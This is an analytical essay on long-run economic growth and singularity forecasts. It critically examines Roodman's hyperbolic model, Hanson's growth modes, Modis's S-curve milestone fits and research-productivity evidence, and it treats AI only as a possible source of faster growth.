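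The doubling time of gross world product (GWP) has stopped shrinking and, if anything, has become slightly longer. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by an average of 3.7 per cent a year. Doubling it again by 2032 would require average growth of about 5.5 per cent a year, but the International Monetary Fund estimates that world output grew by a little over 3 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, a doubling takes more than 20 years.

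### Two centuries of steady growth per head

Countries at the technological frontier show even less sign of acceleration. Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, with remarkably little change in the trend. World output has grown about a hundredfold over the same period. If the size of the world economy set the pace of innovation with B at 0.55, that pace should have increased about twelvefold. World output grew faster than American income per person because population was rising and poorer countries such as China were catching up. Population growth is now slowing, and a country can only catch up once. Roodman describes the conventional forecast that follows, in which world growth settles at 2.5 per cent a year or less.

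Roodman replies that economists find it harder to explain steady growth than acceleration. Robert Solow's standard growth model produces a constant growth rate because it assumes that technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. If societies can also invest in technology, growth no longer settles at a constant rate. In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Twice the labour, capital and skills produce twice as much, and twice the technology doubles that again, so output rises to 4. Investment is now four times as large, so it adds four units to each input. Each input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6, or 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

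One proposed explanation for the steady growth is steady population growth. But American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while growth in output per person hardly changed. Roodman concludes that the past two centuries might be a temporary departure from the long-run acceleration. This is possible, but those centuries are also the best-measured part of the record. The acceleration in his series comes largely from earlier periods, when the figures are rough, and from the one-time escape from subsistence. The example also assumes that people keep investing the same share of output in every input, including labour, which falling birth rates contradict.

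Roodman does not expect infinite output in 2047. He names three things the model leaves out that would matter more as growth sped up. New technologies take time to spread, so growth cannot feed back on itself instantly. People change how much they save, invest and consume when their circumstances change. The economy also depends on natural resources, which it can use up. When he added resources to a version of the model with several inputs, output shot up as before, exhausted the resources and collapsed to almost nothing.

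He therefore interprets the infinity as a sign of instability. If the long-run pattern continues, he expects another economic explosion of some kind, most plausibly through AI, but he also takes the mathematics as a warning of possible collapse. This is a much weaker claim than forecasting a singularity in the 2040s, and it fits the evidence better. The feedback between people and ideas explains why growth sped up for thousands of years, but the model does not establish when the present steady growth will end, or whether growth will then speed up or slow down.

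## Steady acceleration or a few separate jumps

Income per person has grown at a steady rate for two centuries, which fits poorly with a theory of continuous acceleration. This is less surprising if the world economy normally grows at a constant rate and only rarely switches to a faster one. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), divides human history into three growth modes, hunting, farming and industry, each with a roughly constant doubling time. A forecaster who accepts this description has to ask whether another mode is coming and how fast the economy would grow in it.

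### Hunting, farming and industry

Hanson took most of his data from the economic historian Brad DeLong (1998), who had estimated world output as far back as a million years ago. Nobody recorded incomes for most of that time, so DeLong inferred them from population, assuming that poor populations grow faster when their members have higher incomes. For the years since 1800, he added a fourfold rise in output per person to the usual estimates, because about three quarters of modern spending goes to kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones, based largely on genetic evidence, of 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million in 750,000 BCE. The finished series has 54 data points.

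Hanson's first model adds exponentials together. Every growth mode is present from the beginning, but the faster ones start tiny. A sector that makes up a thousandth of the economy needs ten doublings to catch up with the rest if the rest is stagnant, and after that the whole economy grows at roughly the sector's pace. With four exponentials, the model's average error was 1.8 per cent. The best simple hyperbola had an average error of 10 per cent and went to infinity in 2004, four years after the data ended.

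One of the four exponentials, with a doubling time of 58 years, was hard to interpret. It was the largest term from 1730 to 1903, and seemed to be there only because a plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt. Hanson's preferred model drops it and combines an older mode x with a newer mode y by a more flexible rule:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is ordinary addition. A larger a makes the switch to the faster mode more sudden, and an a close to zero spreads it over many doublings. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. To explain the difference, he suggests that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology improved farming. The model's average error is 1.7 per cent.

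| Mode | Doubling time | Largest from | Times faster than the mode before | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 152 | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 246 | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 144 | more than 9.2 |

The first row describes the size of the largest animal brains, not an economy. Hanson includes it because an economy of human-like creatures could not exist until such brains had evolved.

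The small errors are weaker evidence than they look. Each of Hanson's models has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola needs three at most. Estimates of ancient population may also be wrong by 75 per cent or more, so a curve that comes within 2 per cent of them is partly fitting guesswork.

### A doubling every two weeks

Hanson forecasts the next growth mode by assuming that its speed-up will resemble the earlier ones. The industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. It grew 144 times faster than the farming economy, and another speed-up of that size would give a doubling time of 2.3 weeks. Farming grew 246 times faster than hunting, and a speed-up of that size would give one of 1.3 weeks. The speed-up from brain growth to hunting gives a figure in between, but it compares animal anatomy with economic output. The forecast therefore rests on two comparable transitions,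 or three if the one from brain growth is included.

In the May 2000 version, Hanson called this a remarkably precise estimate and concluded that the world would probably see such a change within a century. In the more cautious October 2000 revision, he writes that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time measured in days, and that the world "could" see one.

The model with four exponentials gives no such precise forecast. In it, the industrial economy doubles every 15 years, and the past speed-ups were by factors of about 4, 15, 150 and 270. If the next speed-up is similar to one of these, the new doubling time could be four years, one year, five weeks or three weeks. An economy that doubles every four years grows by 19 per cent a year, which would be extraordinary, but people could still plan ahead. The two models fit the past almost equally well, so we cannot use the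 data to choose between their forecasts.

The date is even less certain. Hanson estimated it by assuming that each mode multiplies world output by a similar factor before the next one takes over. In his preferred model, this puts the next mode's arrival in 1976 or 1996, or in 2072 if industry lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did. A different way of counting the doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. With four exponentials, the dates range from 1963 to 2162.

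A new growth mode might begin with little warning. In Hanson's illustration, a mode in which the economy doubles every 2.3 weeks first noticeably affects growth in 2041. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

Roodman points out that such jumps can also add up to a mathematical singularity. Suppose each new mode is 150 times faster than the last and lasts for nine doublings. A mode that doubles every two weeks would then last 18 weeks, the next one 20 hours and the one after that eight minutes. Infinitely many modes would fit into less than 19 weeks. Hanson does not expect this, because he thinks the economy would run into physical limits within a few decades at most.

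### The model's record since 2000

Hanson tested his models by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. World output grew 37-fold in his series. The model with four exponentials forecast 35-fold growth, but his preferred model forecast only 22-fold, because it dated industry's takeover to 2060 with the shorter data, rather than 2020 with the full data. Its estimate of industry's doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years with the shorter data and 6.3 with the full data. Hanson concluded that the models estimate growth rates better than dates.

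The years since 2000 are a fairer test because Hanson had not seen them. He thought in 2000 that the change to industry was still under way. In a passage quoted by Treder (2005) in *Next Big Thing*, he wrote that the world was slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years, which is growth of more than 11 per cent a year. In his preferred model, the growth rate at any time is a weighted average of the two modes' rates. The date of 2020 in the table is when the two weights are equal, not when growth should have jumped. The model gives growth of about 5.1 per cent in 2000 and 5.7 per cent in 2020.

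At those rates, world output would have grown 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. The comparison is slightly unfair because Hanson's data include DeLong's allowance for new kinds of goods, which adds about 0.7 per cent a year. With the same allowance, actual growth was about 2.3-fold, still well short of the forecast but close to the 2.4-fold growth that the four exponentials give. Since 2019, growth has been a little over 3 per cent a year, or about 4 per cent with the allowance, whereas the preferred model gives almost 6 per cent.

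So far, the model with the spectacular forecast has done worse in both tests than the one whose forecasts range from three weeks to four years. No leading economy has ever sustained the 11 per cent growth that Hanson attributes to industry, and the United States and Britain got rich at a fraction of that rate.

The forecast depends heavily on the six-year doubling time. Hanson restated the forecast for a wider audience in 2008 in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, which named machine intelligence as a likely cause of the next jump. In the passage that Econlib (2008) quotes, he expected growth to speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, so that an economy that doubles in about 15 years would double in a week to a month. But 15 years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is three weeks. A range of a week to a month requires a starting doubling time of about six years,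 which the world economy has not reached.

### Ancient population figures and radiocarbon dates

Everyone agrees that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel examined whether this continued a smooth acceleration that began with farming, as Kremer's model implies, or was a single transition. He found almost no evidence of the longer trend, and judged that a single transition fits the evidence at least as well.

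Most of the ancient figures are very unreliable. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. DeLong and Hanson used the same estimates for the years after 10,000 BCE, so the smooth curve and the separate modes are both based partly on the same guesses. Other compilations are no more reliable. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six datasets and calls the method behind all of them "educated guess-work".

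A regression on the whole of history can also make a single jump look like steady acceleration. If a population did not grow at all before 1700 and then grew by exactly 2 per cent a year, the estimated growth exponent, B, would be above zero, because the growth rate is higher when the population is larger. Garfinkel therefore examined the data without the modern period. Starting in 10,000 BCE and adding later data step by step, he found that B was not significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750. When he gave more weight to figures that cover long intervals, B was above zero for most of the period, but mainly because of one figure, for 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began.

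The growth rates in AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* appear to fit a smooth curve better, but the date at which they imply infinite growth depends on the period used. The paper uses DeLong's series without the allowance for new goods, and growth rates in that series rise with the size of the economy as they would if B were between 0.5 and 0.75. The figures for the first five centuries CE imply a date between 1700 and 2000, those for the next five centuries imply a date of about 2100, and those for 1300 to 1950 imply a date in the late twentieth century.

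Radiocarbon dating provides evidence about population that does not depend on one author's guess. Archaeologists count the charcoal, bones and other remains from each period in a region, correct for remains that have decayed, and treat the count as a rough measure of population. In many regions, the counts rise steeply within a few thousand years, often at about the time when intensive farming began, and then stay flat or fall. This looks more like a jump followed by stagnation than smooth acceleration. However, people who settle and start farming also leave different things behind, so the number of remains can rise faster than the number of people. Garfinkel himself thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon evidence was useless for this question.

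The archaeology doesn't clearly favour Hanson either. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he concedes that the early data are "pretty poor" and looks for other tests. His model predicts that growth sped up gradually between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, without the burst of creativity that many archaeologists once placed 50,000 years ago. He cites stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites. But a smooth curve would also produce gradual change, so these finds don't help to choose between it and Hanson's model. They also fit badly with his earlier estimates. With *a* at 2.4, farming's weight in the growth rate rises from a tenth to nine tenths in about 2,400 years, not tens of thousands.

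### The replies from Roodman and Christiano

Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested for a B of 1, as in Kremer's simplest model, even though any B above zero leads to a mathematical singularity. Roodman's own estimate is only 0.55. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. His result for the period up to 1700 was a range from about −0.2 to 0.5, which is compatible with steady exponential growth but also with considerable acceleration. Because the data are so rough, his failure to find a B above zero doesn't show that B is zero.

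Roodman also complains that few people who fit curves to long-run history state their assumptions about the errors, which are the gaps between the curve and the data. If the errors can be anything, every curve fits. A model can fail a test only if it specifies how the errors behave, for example by making each one independent of the last. A long run of errors in one direction would then be evidence against the model. Kremer stated such assumptions, but Hanson did not.

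By this standard, the runs of high and then low values in the industrial era count against Roodman's own model, and he accepts that growth may accelerate in episodes. He objects to Hanson's model mainly because it has no convincing mechanism. Taken literally, the model implies that the beginnings of farming and industry were already growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago.

Hanson suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density, or that people may discover new modes by chance, with more chances in a larger economy. In either case, a new mode might be visible as a small, fast-growing activity long before it affects total output. For instance, world output took around a century to double in 1750, but the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since then. Most activities that outgrow the economy slow down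 once they become a large part of it, though, so rapid growth in one sector is weak evidence that a new mode has begun.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed, in a comment on Garfinkel's review, that the ancient data are too noisy to settle the matter. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same growth rate would have turned the 4 million people of 10,000 BCE into 52 billion by the year 1, so growth must have been much slower in the earlier period. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives 400 million people in the year 1. That is not far from the usual estimates of a few hundred million, so the evidence of acceleration disappears.

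Christiano thinks that because the data are bad, we should fall back on how plausible each model was before anyone looked at the figures. He thinks the smooth curve was more plausible because it is simpler. A model with three growth rates and two switching dates can take many forms, so each one deserves less confidence at the outset, and a good fit from one of them is less impressive. He also argues that people take the jumps seriously mainly because of a general impression that there were agricultural and industrial revolutions, and that this impression rests on evidence no better than the population figures.

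The best data, from 1500 onward, show growth speeding up over several centuries, which Christiano considers a poor match for a clean switch from one exponential growth rate to another. Britain's economy, for example, grew by about 0.6 per cent a year between 1476 and 1781, and then by about 2 per cent a year until the early twentieth century. The earlier rate was slow by modern standards but about eight times as fast as Hanson's farming mode. Garfinkel replied that a worldwide transition would be untidy in any case, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas raised populations elsewhere at around the same time.

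Garfinkel puts more trust in what historians know about how people lived. Before industry, nearly everyone farmed, energy came from plants and muscles, and organised research hardly existed. Christiano answers that a long list of differences makes a jump less likely, because many separate changes would normally come at different times and add up to a smooth rise. That holds only if the changes were independent, and some probably were not. The economic historian Robert Allen argues, for example, that high wages and cheap coal in England made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and that the machines then made further research profitable.

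Christiano is more willing to accept a jump for farming. Total food is the food people find plus the food they grow. The amount they can find fluctuates but hardly increases, so growth in total food could speed up quite suddenly once farming supplied a large share.

The smooth curve is simpler, which is an initial reason to favour it, but that shouldn't count for much against its pattern of errors in the industrial era, when the data are best. The data from before 1500 are too poor to favour either view. It is also possible that growth accelerated smoothly in some periods and jumped in others.

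### The chance of another jump

A smooth hyperbola gives a date for the singularity, although the date moves later when growth falls behind the curve. If growth came in separate modes instead, the industrial mode's constant growth rate doesn't indicate when it will end, but past jumps between modes allow a rough estimate of how often they happen. On Hanson's figures, world output has doubled about 27 times since the hunting mode began, with two jumps in that time, so the chance of a jump is about 7 per cent per doubling. At 20 years per doubling, output would double almost four more times this century, which makes the chance of another jump before 2100 about one in four.

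That figure is very uncertain. Two jumps in 27 doublings are compatible with a true rate of 1 to 27 per cent per doubling, which would put the chance of another jump before 2100 between 3 and nearly 70 per cent.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argues in the Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth* that explosive growth this century remains plausible even if the smooth curve is wrong. He considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess but sees no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern. He uses the history mainly to answer people who demand exceptional evidence for any forecast that breaks with steady growth. Growth has changed pace before, whether smoothly or in jumps, so another change would have precedents.

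This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the past two centuries as the normal state of the world. It is much less useful for estimating the chance of another jump, because the calculation above assumes that the two past transitions came from the same random process. If farming depended on a warmer climate and suitable plants, and industry depended on English wages and coal, the transitions had different causes, and we cannot estimate how often such transitions happen by counting them. They would have more in common under Hanson's threshold explanation, in which a growing economy keeps reaching sizes that make something new possible. But Hanson identifies each threshold only after the economy has crossed it, so he cannot tell whether there is another one ahead.

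## Whether the curve is the first half of an S-curve

A logistic curve speeds up for the first half of its course and then slows, so acceleration need not end in another jump or in a singularity. People living near the curve's midpoint could look back on a history much like ours. Modis, who compiled one of the two milestone lists behind Korotayev's hyperbola, has argued since 2002 that we live near that midpoint. He thinks change is now at its fastest and that milestones will soon begin to arrive further apart.

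### Modis's forecasts since 2002

In 2002, Modis plotted the complexity gain of each milestone against the milestone's number in the list. He calculated the gain as one divided by the time until the next milestone. He then fitted an exponential and a bell-shaped curve to the data. The bell-shaped curve shows how much a logistic grows at each step. It rises like an exponential, peaks at the logistic's midpoint and then falls symmetrically.

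He preferred the bell curve, which had a confidence level of 70 per cent against 30 for the exponential. These figures come from a chi-square test. They mean roughly that random errors would make a correct curve fit at least this badly 70 or 30 per cent of the time, not that the curves have a 70 or 30 per cent chance of being right. Statisticians usually reject a curve when the figure falls below 5 per cent, so this test did not rule out the exponential.

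Modis also argued that the exponential defies common sense, because it allows no change after 2026. But he drew an odd conclusion from the symmetry of his own curve, that the universe was about halfway through its life and would end in roughly 15 billion years.

The forecasts have moved since then:

| Year of paper | Next milestones on the bell curve | Next milestones on the exponential |
|---|---|---|
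| 2002 | 2038, 2083, 2152 | 2013, 2020, 2023 |
| 2012 and 2022 | 2033, 2078, 2146 | 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020, 2021 |
| 2025 | 2050–2052, 2085–2092 | – |
| 2026 | about 2050 | – |

The move from 2038 to 2033 appears to be a correction. The bell curve gave a gap of 38 years after the internet milestone, which Modis dates to 1995, but the 2002 article counted the 38 years from 2000.

In a 2020 update, Modis reported that an exponential would have brought milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2022) raised the number of missing milestones to five. The exponential's predictions failed, and Korotayev's hyperbola does little better. Starting from 1995, its formula for Modis's list gives further milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and late 2026.

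However, Modis also decides what counts as a milestone. When someone told him that Facebook was as important as the internet, he asked whether Thomas Edison would have thought so, and left Facebook out.

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counted AI as a milestone of 2023, comparable in importance to the internet. That was ten years earlier than the bell curve had forecast and about fourteen years later than the exponential had. The bell curve was closer, but its error is a problem for a theory of slowing change. The shortest gap between milestones on the 2002 curve is nearly 38 years, at its peak. The actual gap was 28 years, so change had gone faster than the curve's supposed maximum.

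Modis considers the old and new results largely compatible. But the new curve's peak is about 40 per cent higher, with a shortest gap of 27 years instead of 38. The peak has also moved from about 1990 to about 2015, if we convert milestone numbers into dates the same way for both papers. In both papers, it lies just beyond the last milestone whose gain Modis could calculate. Kelly complained that the singularity moves with the observer, and so far Modis's peak has also moved with the observer.

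### Fourteen milestones from fire to AI

For the new list, Modis dropped the early universe and began with the domestication of fire. He combined Carl Sagan's and Paul Boyer's lists with one he had made with a colleague and one he had obtained from ChatGPT and edited. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. Two of them and two other scientists each suggested one or two additions. He grouped the resulting 128 events into 14 clusters and counted each cluster as one milestone.

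In May 2026, Modis used a version of this list based on the 56 events that at least two contributors had named. As in 2002, he treated all the milestones as equally important and calculated each one's complexity gain from the time until the next. The internet's gain is 1/28, or 0.036. AI has no gain yet, because nobody knows when the next milestone will come, so Modis fitted the bell curve to the other 13 milestones.

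The formula for the gain at milestone number x is

gain = M·α / [(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀)))·(1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))]

M is the total of all gains, past and future, α sets how steeply the curve rises, and x₀ is the position of the peak. Modis found an x₀ of 13.71, between the internet (13) and AI (14), and reported an R² of 0.98. The next cluster, around 2050, might combine bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. It should add less complexity than AI.

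The paper gives no exponential fit, but the published dates are enough to calculate one. The table compares the most recent gaps, in years, with those from Modis's curve and from an exponential fitted to the logarithms of the 13 gains.

| Milestone | Actual gap | Modis's curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing | 287 | 318 | 354 |
| Industrial Revolution | 103 | 149 | 154 |
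| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 46 | 74 | 67 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 46 | 42 | 29 |
| Internet, human genome | 28 | 29 | 13 |
| AI | unknown | 27 | 5.5 |

On this logarithmic scale, which gives ancient and recent milestones equal weight, Modis's bell curve accounts for 98.1 per cent of the variation in the gains and the exponential for 97.9 per cent. The bell curve's high R² is therefore no reason to prefer it. But the two curves give different forecasts. The bell curve puts the next milestone in 2050, while the exponential puts it in 2028 and all later milestones before about 2033.

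The last known gap favours Modis, because it was 28 years and the exponential gives only 13. But this is a single gap, and its length depends on dating the arrival of AI to 2023. Modis sees a recent slowing in how fast the gaps shrink, which is fair, since two of them are equal. However, none of the actual gaps in the table is longer than the one before it, so the lengthening appears only in the forecast.

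A believer in the singularity could use the same list. If the time left until the singularity halves with each milestone, as it roughly does on Korotayev's hyperbola, the singularity would come in 2051, 28 years after the AI milestone. Modis expects his next, smaller milestone at almost the same time.

Modis also cites population growth as separate evidence. On his fitted curve, the yearly increase in world population peaked in 1997, about 23 to 25 years before the projected peak in complexity, and he notes that a newborn needs about that long to grow up and contribute. He grants that this does not prove a causal link. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the date of the complexity peak comes from the same extrapolation that the match is meant to support. His other argument, an analogy with cream mixing into coffee, cannot be used to date the peak.

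### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Modis's difficulty is general. Suppose a quantity stands at 1,000 today and has doubled about every 20 years. The table compares three possible curves for its past and future: an exponential and two logistics, one with a ceiling of 10 million and the other with a ceiling of 100,000.

| | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10 million | Ceiling of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
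| 200 years ago | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 100 years ago | 31.3 | 31.3 | 31.6 |
| Today | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In 100 years | 32,000 | 31,900 | 24,400 |
| In 200 years | 1.02 million | 929,000 | 91,200 |
| In 300 years | 32.8 million | 7.7 million | 99,700 |

The three versions never differ by more than about 1 per cent over the past two centuries, but 300 years from now the largest is more than 300 times the smallest. To choose between them now, a forecaster would need data far more accurate than any estimate of ancient population or output.

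In his 2012 chapter, Modis worked out when a logistic curve separates from an exponential with the same beginning. If the logistic has reached a share p of its ceiling, the exponential is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p) of the logistic's value. The excess is 1 per cent when the logistic is at 1 per cent of its ceiling, 15 per cent when it is at 13 per cent, and 100 per cent at the midpoint. Modis takes an excess of 15 per cent as the point where people can no longer confuse the two curves, and the logistic can still grow roughly sevenfold from there. That threshold suits good modern statistics, but estimates of ancient population may be wrong by 75 per cent, and the excess is larger than an error of that size only after the logistic has reached 43 per cent of its ceiling.

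S-curves fitted to world population can have very different ceilings. One that Modis fitted to data from the time of Christ to 2000 levels off at 1.75 trillion people in about 2700. He warned that the uncertainty was very large, and a simulation study put it at up to 75 per cent either way. His fit to the data since 1950 gives 9 billion people in 2040, with growth close to its end. The data since 1950 show growth slowing, which the long series hides because its points are 50 years apart.

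S-curves can forecast well once a bend is visible. Modis fitted one to American deaths from AIDS up to 1988 and correctly predicted that they would level off in the mid-1990s at a little over 2 per cent of all deaths. But a bend can also mislead. In 2005 he concluded that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of the population, but it has since passed 90 per cent.

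Modis's milestone forecast is harder to defend than either of these, because he has no long run of data after the bend. It also uses the same kind of list as the singularity forecasts and relies on the same assumption that every entry matters equally. Modis accepts that people forget old events, but replies that the few most important milestones should still be remembered, and that his fit depends mainly on the six since the Renaissance. Relying on a short, familiar period does reduce the danger of forgetting, but it also means that six dates largely determine a curve meant to describe 700,000 years.

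### The singularity date as an inflection point

In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, Korotayev also expects a slowdown, and treats 2027 and 2029, the end dates of his hyperbolas, as an inflection point. His model case is world population, which began to diverge from its own hyperbola in the early 1970s, about half a century before that curve's end date. He puts the turning point for both population and world output at 1973. He believes the pace of evolution as a whole has also begun to fall.

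Population growth proves that a hyperbola can fit for centuries and then fail without an explosion. But the two lists behind the milestone curve contain little sign that it has turned. After 1950, Modis's list has a gap of 45 years, slightly longer than the 38 or so that Korotayev's formula gives, while Panov's has a gap of 41 years, slightly shorter than the formula's 43 or so. Korotayev also chose the end dates to fit these points, which would hide the beginning of a turn. The 28-year gap before AI is better evidence of a turn, since the formula gives about 17 years, but it is only one gap.

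Population growth also slowed for a measurable reason, the fall in birth rates. To explain a slowdown in change generally, Korotayev quotes David LePoire, who has written with him about the singularity. LePoire blames more expensive energy, limited natural resources, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics and the cost of looking after the environment. These could slow change, but they come from outside the milestone data, and an inflection date calculated from milestones doesn't show how strong their effect is.

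LePoire, in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, grants that Modis's data fit either half a logistic or the approach to a singularity. He combines the two in one equation, in which y is the share of the ceiling already reached:

dy/dt = k·[y·(1 − y)]²

The percentage growth rate is then k·y·(1 − y)². While y is small, this is almost exactly k·y, which is hyperbolic growth with an exponent, B, of 1. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 2 per cent below the hyperbola's. At 10 per cent, it is 19 per cent below. The growth rate peaks at a third of the ceiling, and the yearly increase peaks at half. Anyone who accepts the hyperbola as a description of the past can therefore also accept LePoire's equation and forecast a slowdown instead of growth to infinity, with the start of the slowdown depending on the ceiling they choose.

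LePoire, in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, expects progress to continue after an inflection point, with less of the stress that rapid change causes. If the inflection came in 2000, he suggests, the twentieth century is a guide to the twenty-first, because the pace of change would stay high for some time but no longer rise. The twenty-first century could then bring as much upheaval as the twentieth, which would hardly feel like stagnation to the people living through it.

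### When one S-curve follows another

Kurzweil accepts that every technology levels off but expects a new one to take over each time, so in his view a bend in one technology's curve is no evidence that the overall trend is about to bend. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and critic, suggested that Kurzweil had picked points to fit his curves. Kurzweil replied in *One Half an Argument* that adding more machines to the graph makes both the trend and the S-curves within it clearer.

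Modis (2011), in *there will be no singularity extended*, agrees that S-curves cascade but says that periods of slow growth separate them. As a first approximation, he expects each lull to last about as long as the burst before it. Kurzweil's computing data fit this pattern poorly because their doubling times shrink.

Modis's stronger reply is that the small S-curves can add up to a larger one with its own ceiling. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, until there were none left to find. LePoire sees the same pattern in fundamental physics and places the midpoint of the whole series of fields in the 1920s. He estimates that string physics will be half complete in 2030, but this would be hard to check even afterwards.

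According to Modis, the small curves last longest near the middle of the large one and get shorter towards its end. He estimates that a technology is about 87 per cent exhausted when models of a product based on it change three times as often as they used to. Kurzweil draws the opposite conclusion from shortening paradigms, which he treats as a sign of acceleration. Modis applied his rule to Microsoft Windows. XP had lasted longest and later versions had shorter lives, so he expected the series to end by the late 2020s. Windows 10 then went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP had, so XP was not the midpoint of the series.

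Kurzweil describes growth in computing as a series of S-curves, with each technology replacing the last. Five successful replacements are a reason to expect a sixth, but chemists could have made the same argument after four waves of new elements. A large S-curve made of smaller ones looks exponential in its early stages, just as a simple one does, and we can't tell from past replacements where it will level off.

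### Whether the AI of 2025 and 2026 counts as a milestone

Modis dates a milestone to when society begins to feel its effects, and he merges events that are close together in time. His entry for modern physics also includes electricity, the telephone, the car, the aeroplane and the First World War. By the same method, the AI advances of 2025 and 2026 count as part of the 2023 milestone, not as a new one.

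Rapid progress in AI could appear in Modis's data as a slowdown. Because Modis averages the dates within a cluster, adding later advances in AI would move the milestone later and lengthen the gap since the internet. If the average moved to 2026, the gap would grow from 28 to 31 years, and the internet's complexity gain would fall from 0.036 to 0.032.

Someone else could reasonably list AI that carries out research as a milestone of 2026, separate from AI that answers questions. The gap after 2023 would then be three years and the gain would be 0.33, about nine times the peak of Modis's curve. That single entry would be enough to overturn the forecast of a slowdown. Modis holds that people recognised most milestones at once, as they did the internet and AI, but people can recognise two advances at once and still disagree about whether to count them as one milestone or two.

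Assuming that all milestones are equally important also creates a problem for both Modis and his opponents, because it gives AI the same weight as the wheel and writing, however large AI's effects turn out to be. If present AI systems led directly to an intelligence explosion, Modis's method could count the whole explosion as part of milestone 14.

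## Bottlenecks that a growth curve does not show

For about half a century, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every couple of years. The doublings form a straight line on a semi-log plot, but the line doesn't show that each doubling took more work than the last. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that a doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers when the paper was written as in the early 1970s.

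Curves of population, output and milestones leave out the inputs that growth depends on. A forecaster who extends one of these curves assumes that the inputs will keep growing or that something will replace them. The premise that nothing will stop the acceleration soon therefore needs evidence from outside the curve.

### The rising cost of ideas

Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in other industries, products and firms. Research effort had risen substantially, while progress per researcher had fallen sharply. The blog Nintil mentions a 2020 follow-up study that reached a similar result outside the United States.

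Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the chip figures, describes research with an equation that allows for this. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, write it as

dQ/dt = q·R^λ·Q^φ

Here Q is the stock of ideas, R is spending on research and q is a constant. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling R less than doubles the flow of new ideas. The exponent φ is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if people found the easy ideas first, leaving harder ones to find.

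Jones and Tonetti set λ at 1 and φ at −2, based on the work of Bloom and colleagues. Dividing both sides by Q then gives

growth rate of ideas = q·R / Q³

Each time the stock of ideas doubles, research spending has to rise eightfold to keep ideas growing at the same rate. In the long run, ideas grow only a third as fast as research spending.

Chips were a much easier case. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* counts about 25 doublings since the early 1970s. If research effort rose 18-fold over that period, each doubling took only about 12 per cent more researchers than the one before. The post also objects to the word "harder", because chips had become 32 million times as dense and it seems odd to expect the next doubling to take no more people than the first. That objection to the wording is fair, but a forecaster still has to account for the extra researchers.

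*Draft for comment* argues that ideas getting harder to find does not by itself imply stagnation, because research effort can grow too. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) notes that the number of researchers has grown exponentially for 80 years, while income per person has grown at only a constant rate. If population growth slows this century, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly, and so will income. Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible for this reason.

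Roodman replies that total output can accelerate even while the returns to research fall. Suppose a society doubles its workers, machines and research spending. The extra workers and machines double output. With the exponents above, the extra research eventually multiplies technology by 1.26, so output rises about 2.5-fold in total. The society can then more than double its inputs, and the next round of growth is faster, even though each unit of research achieves less than before.

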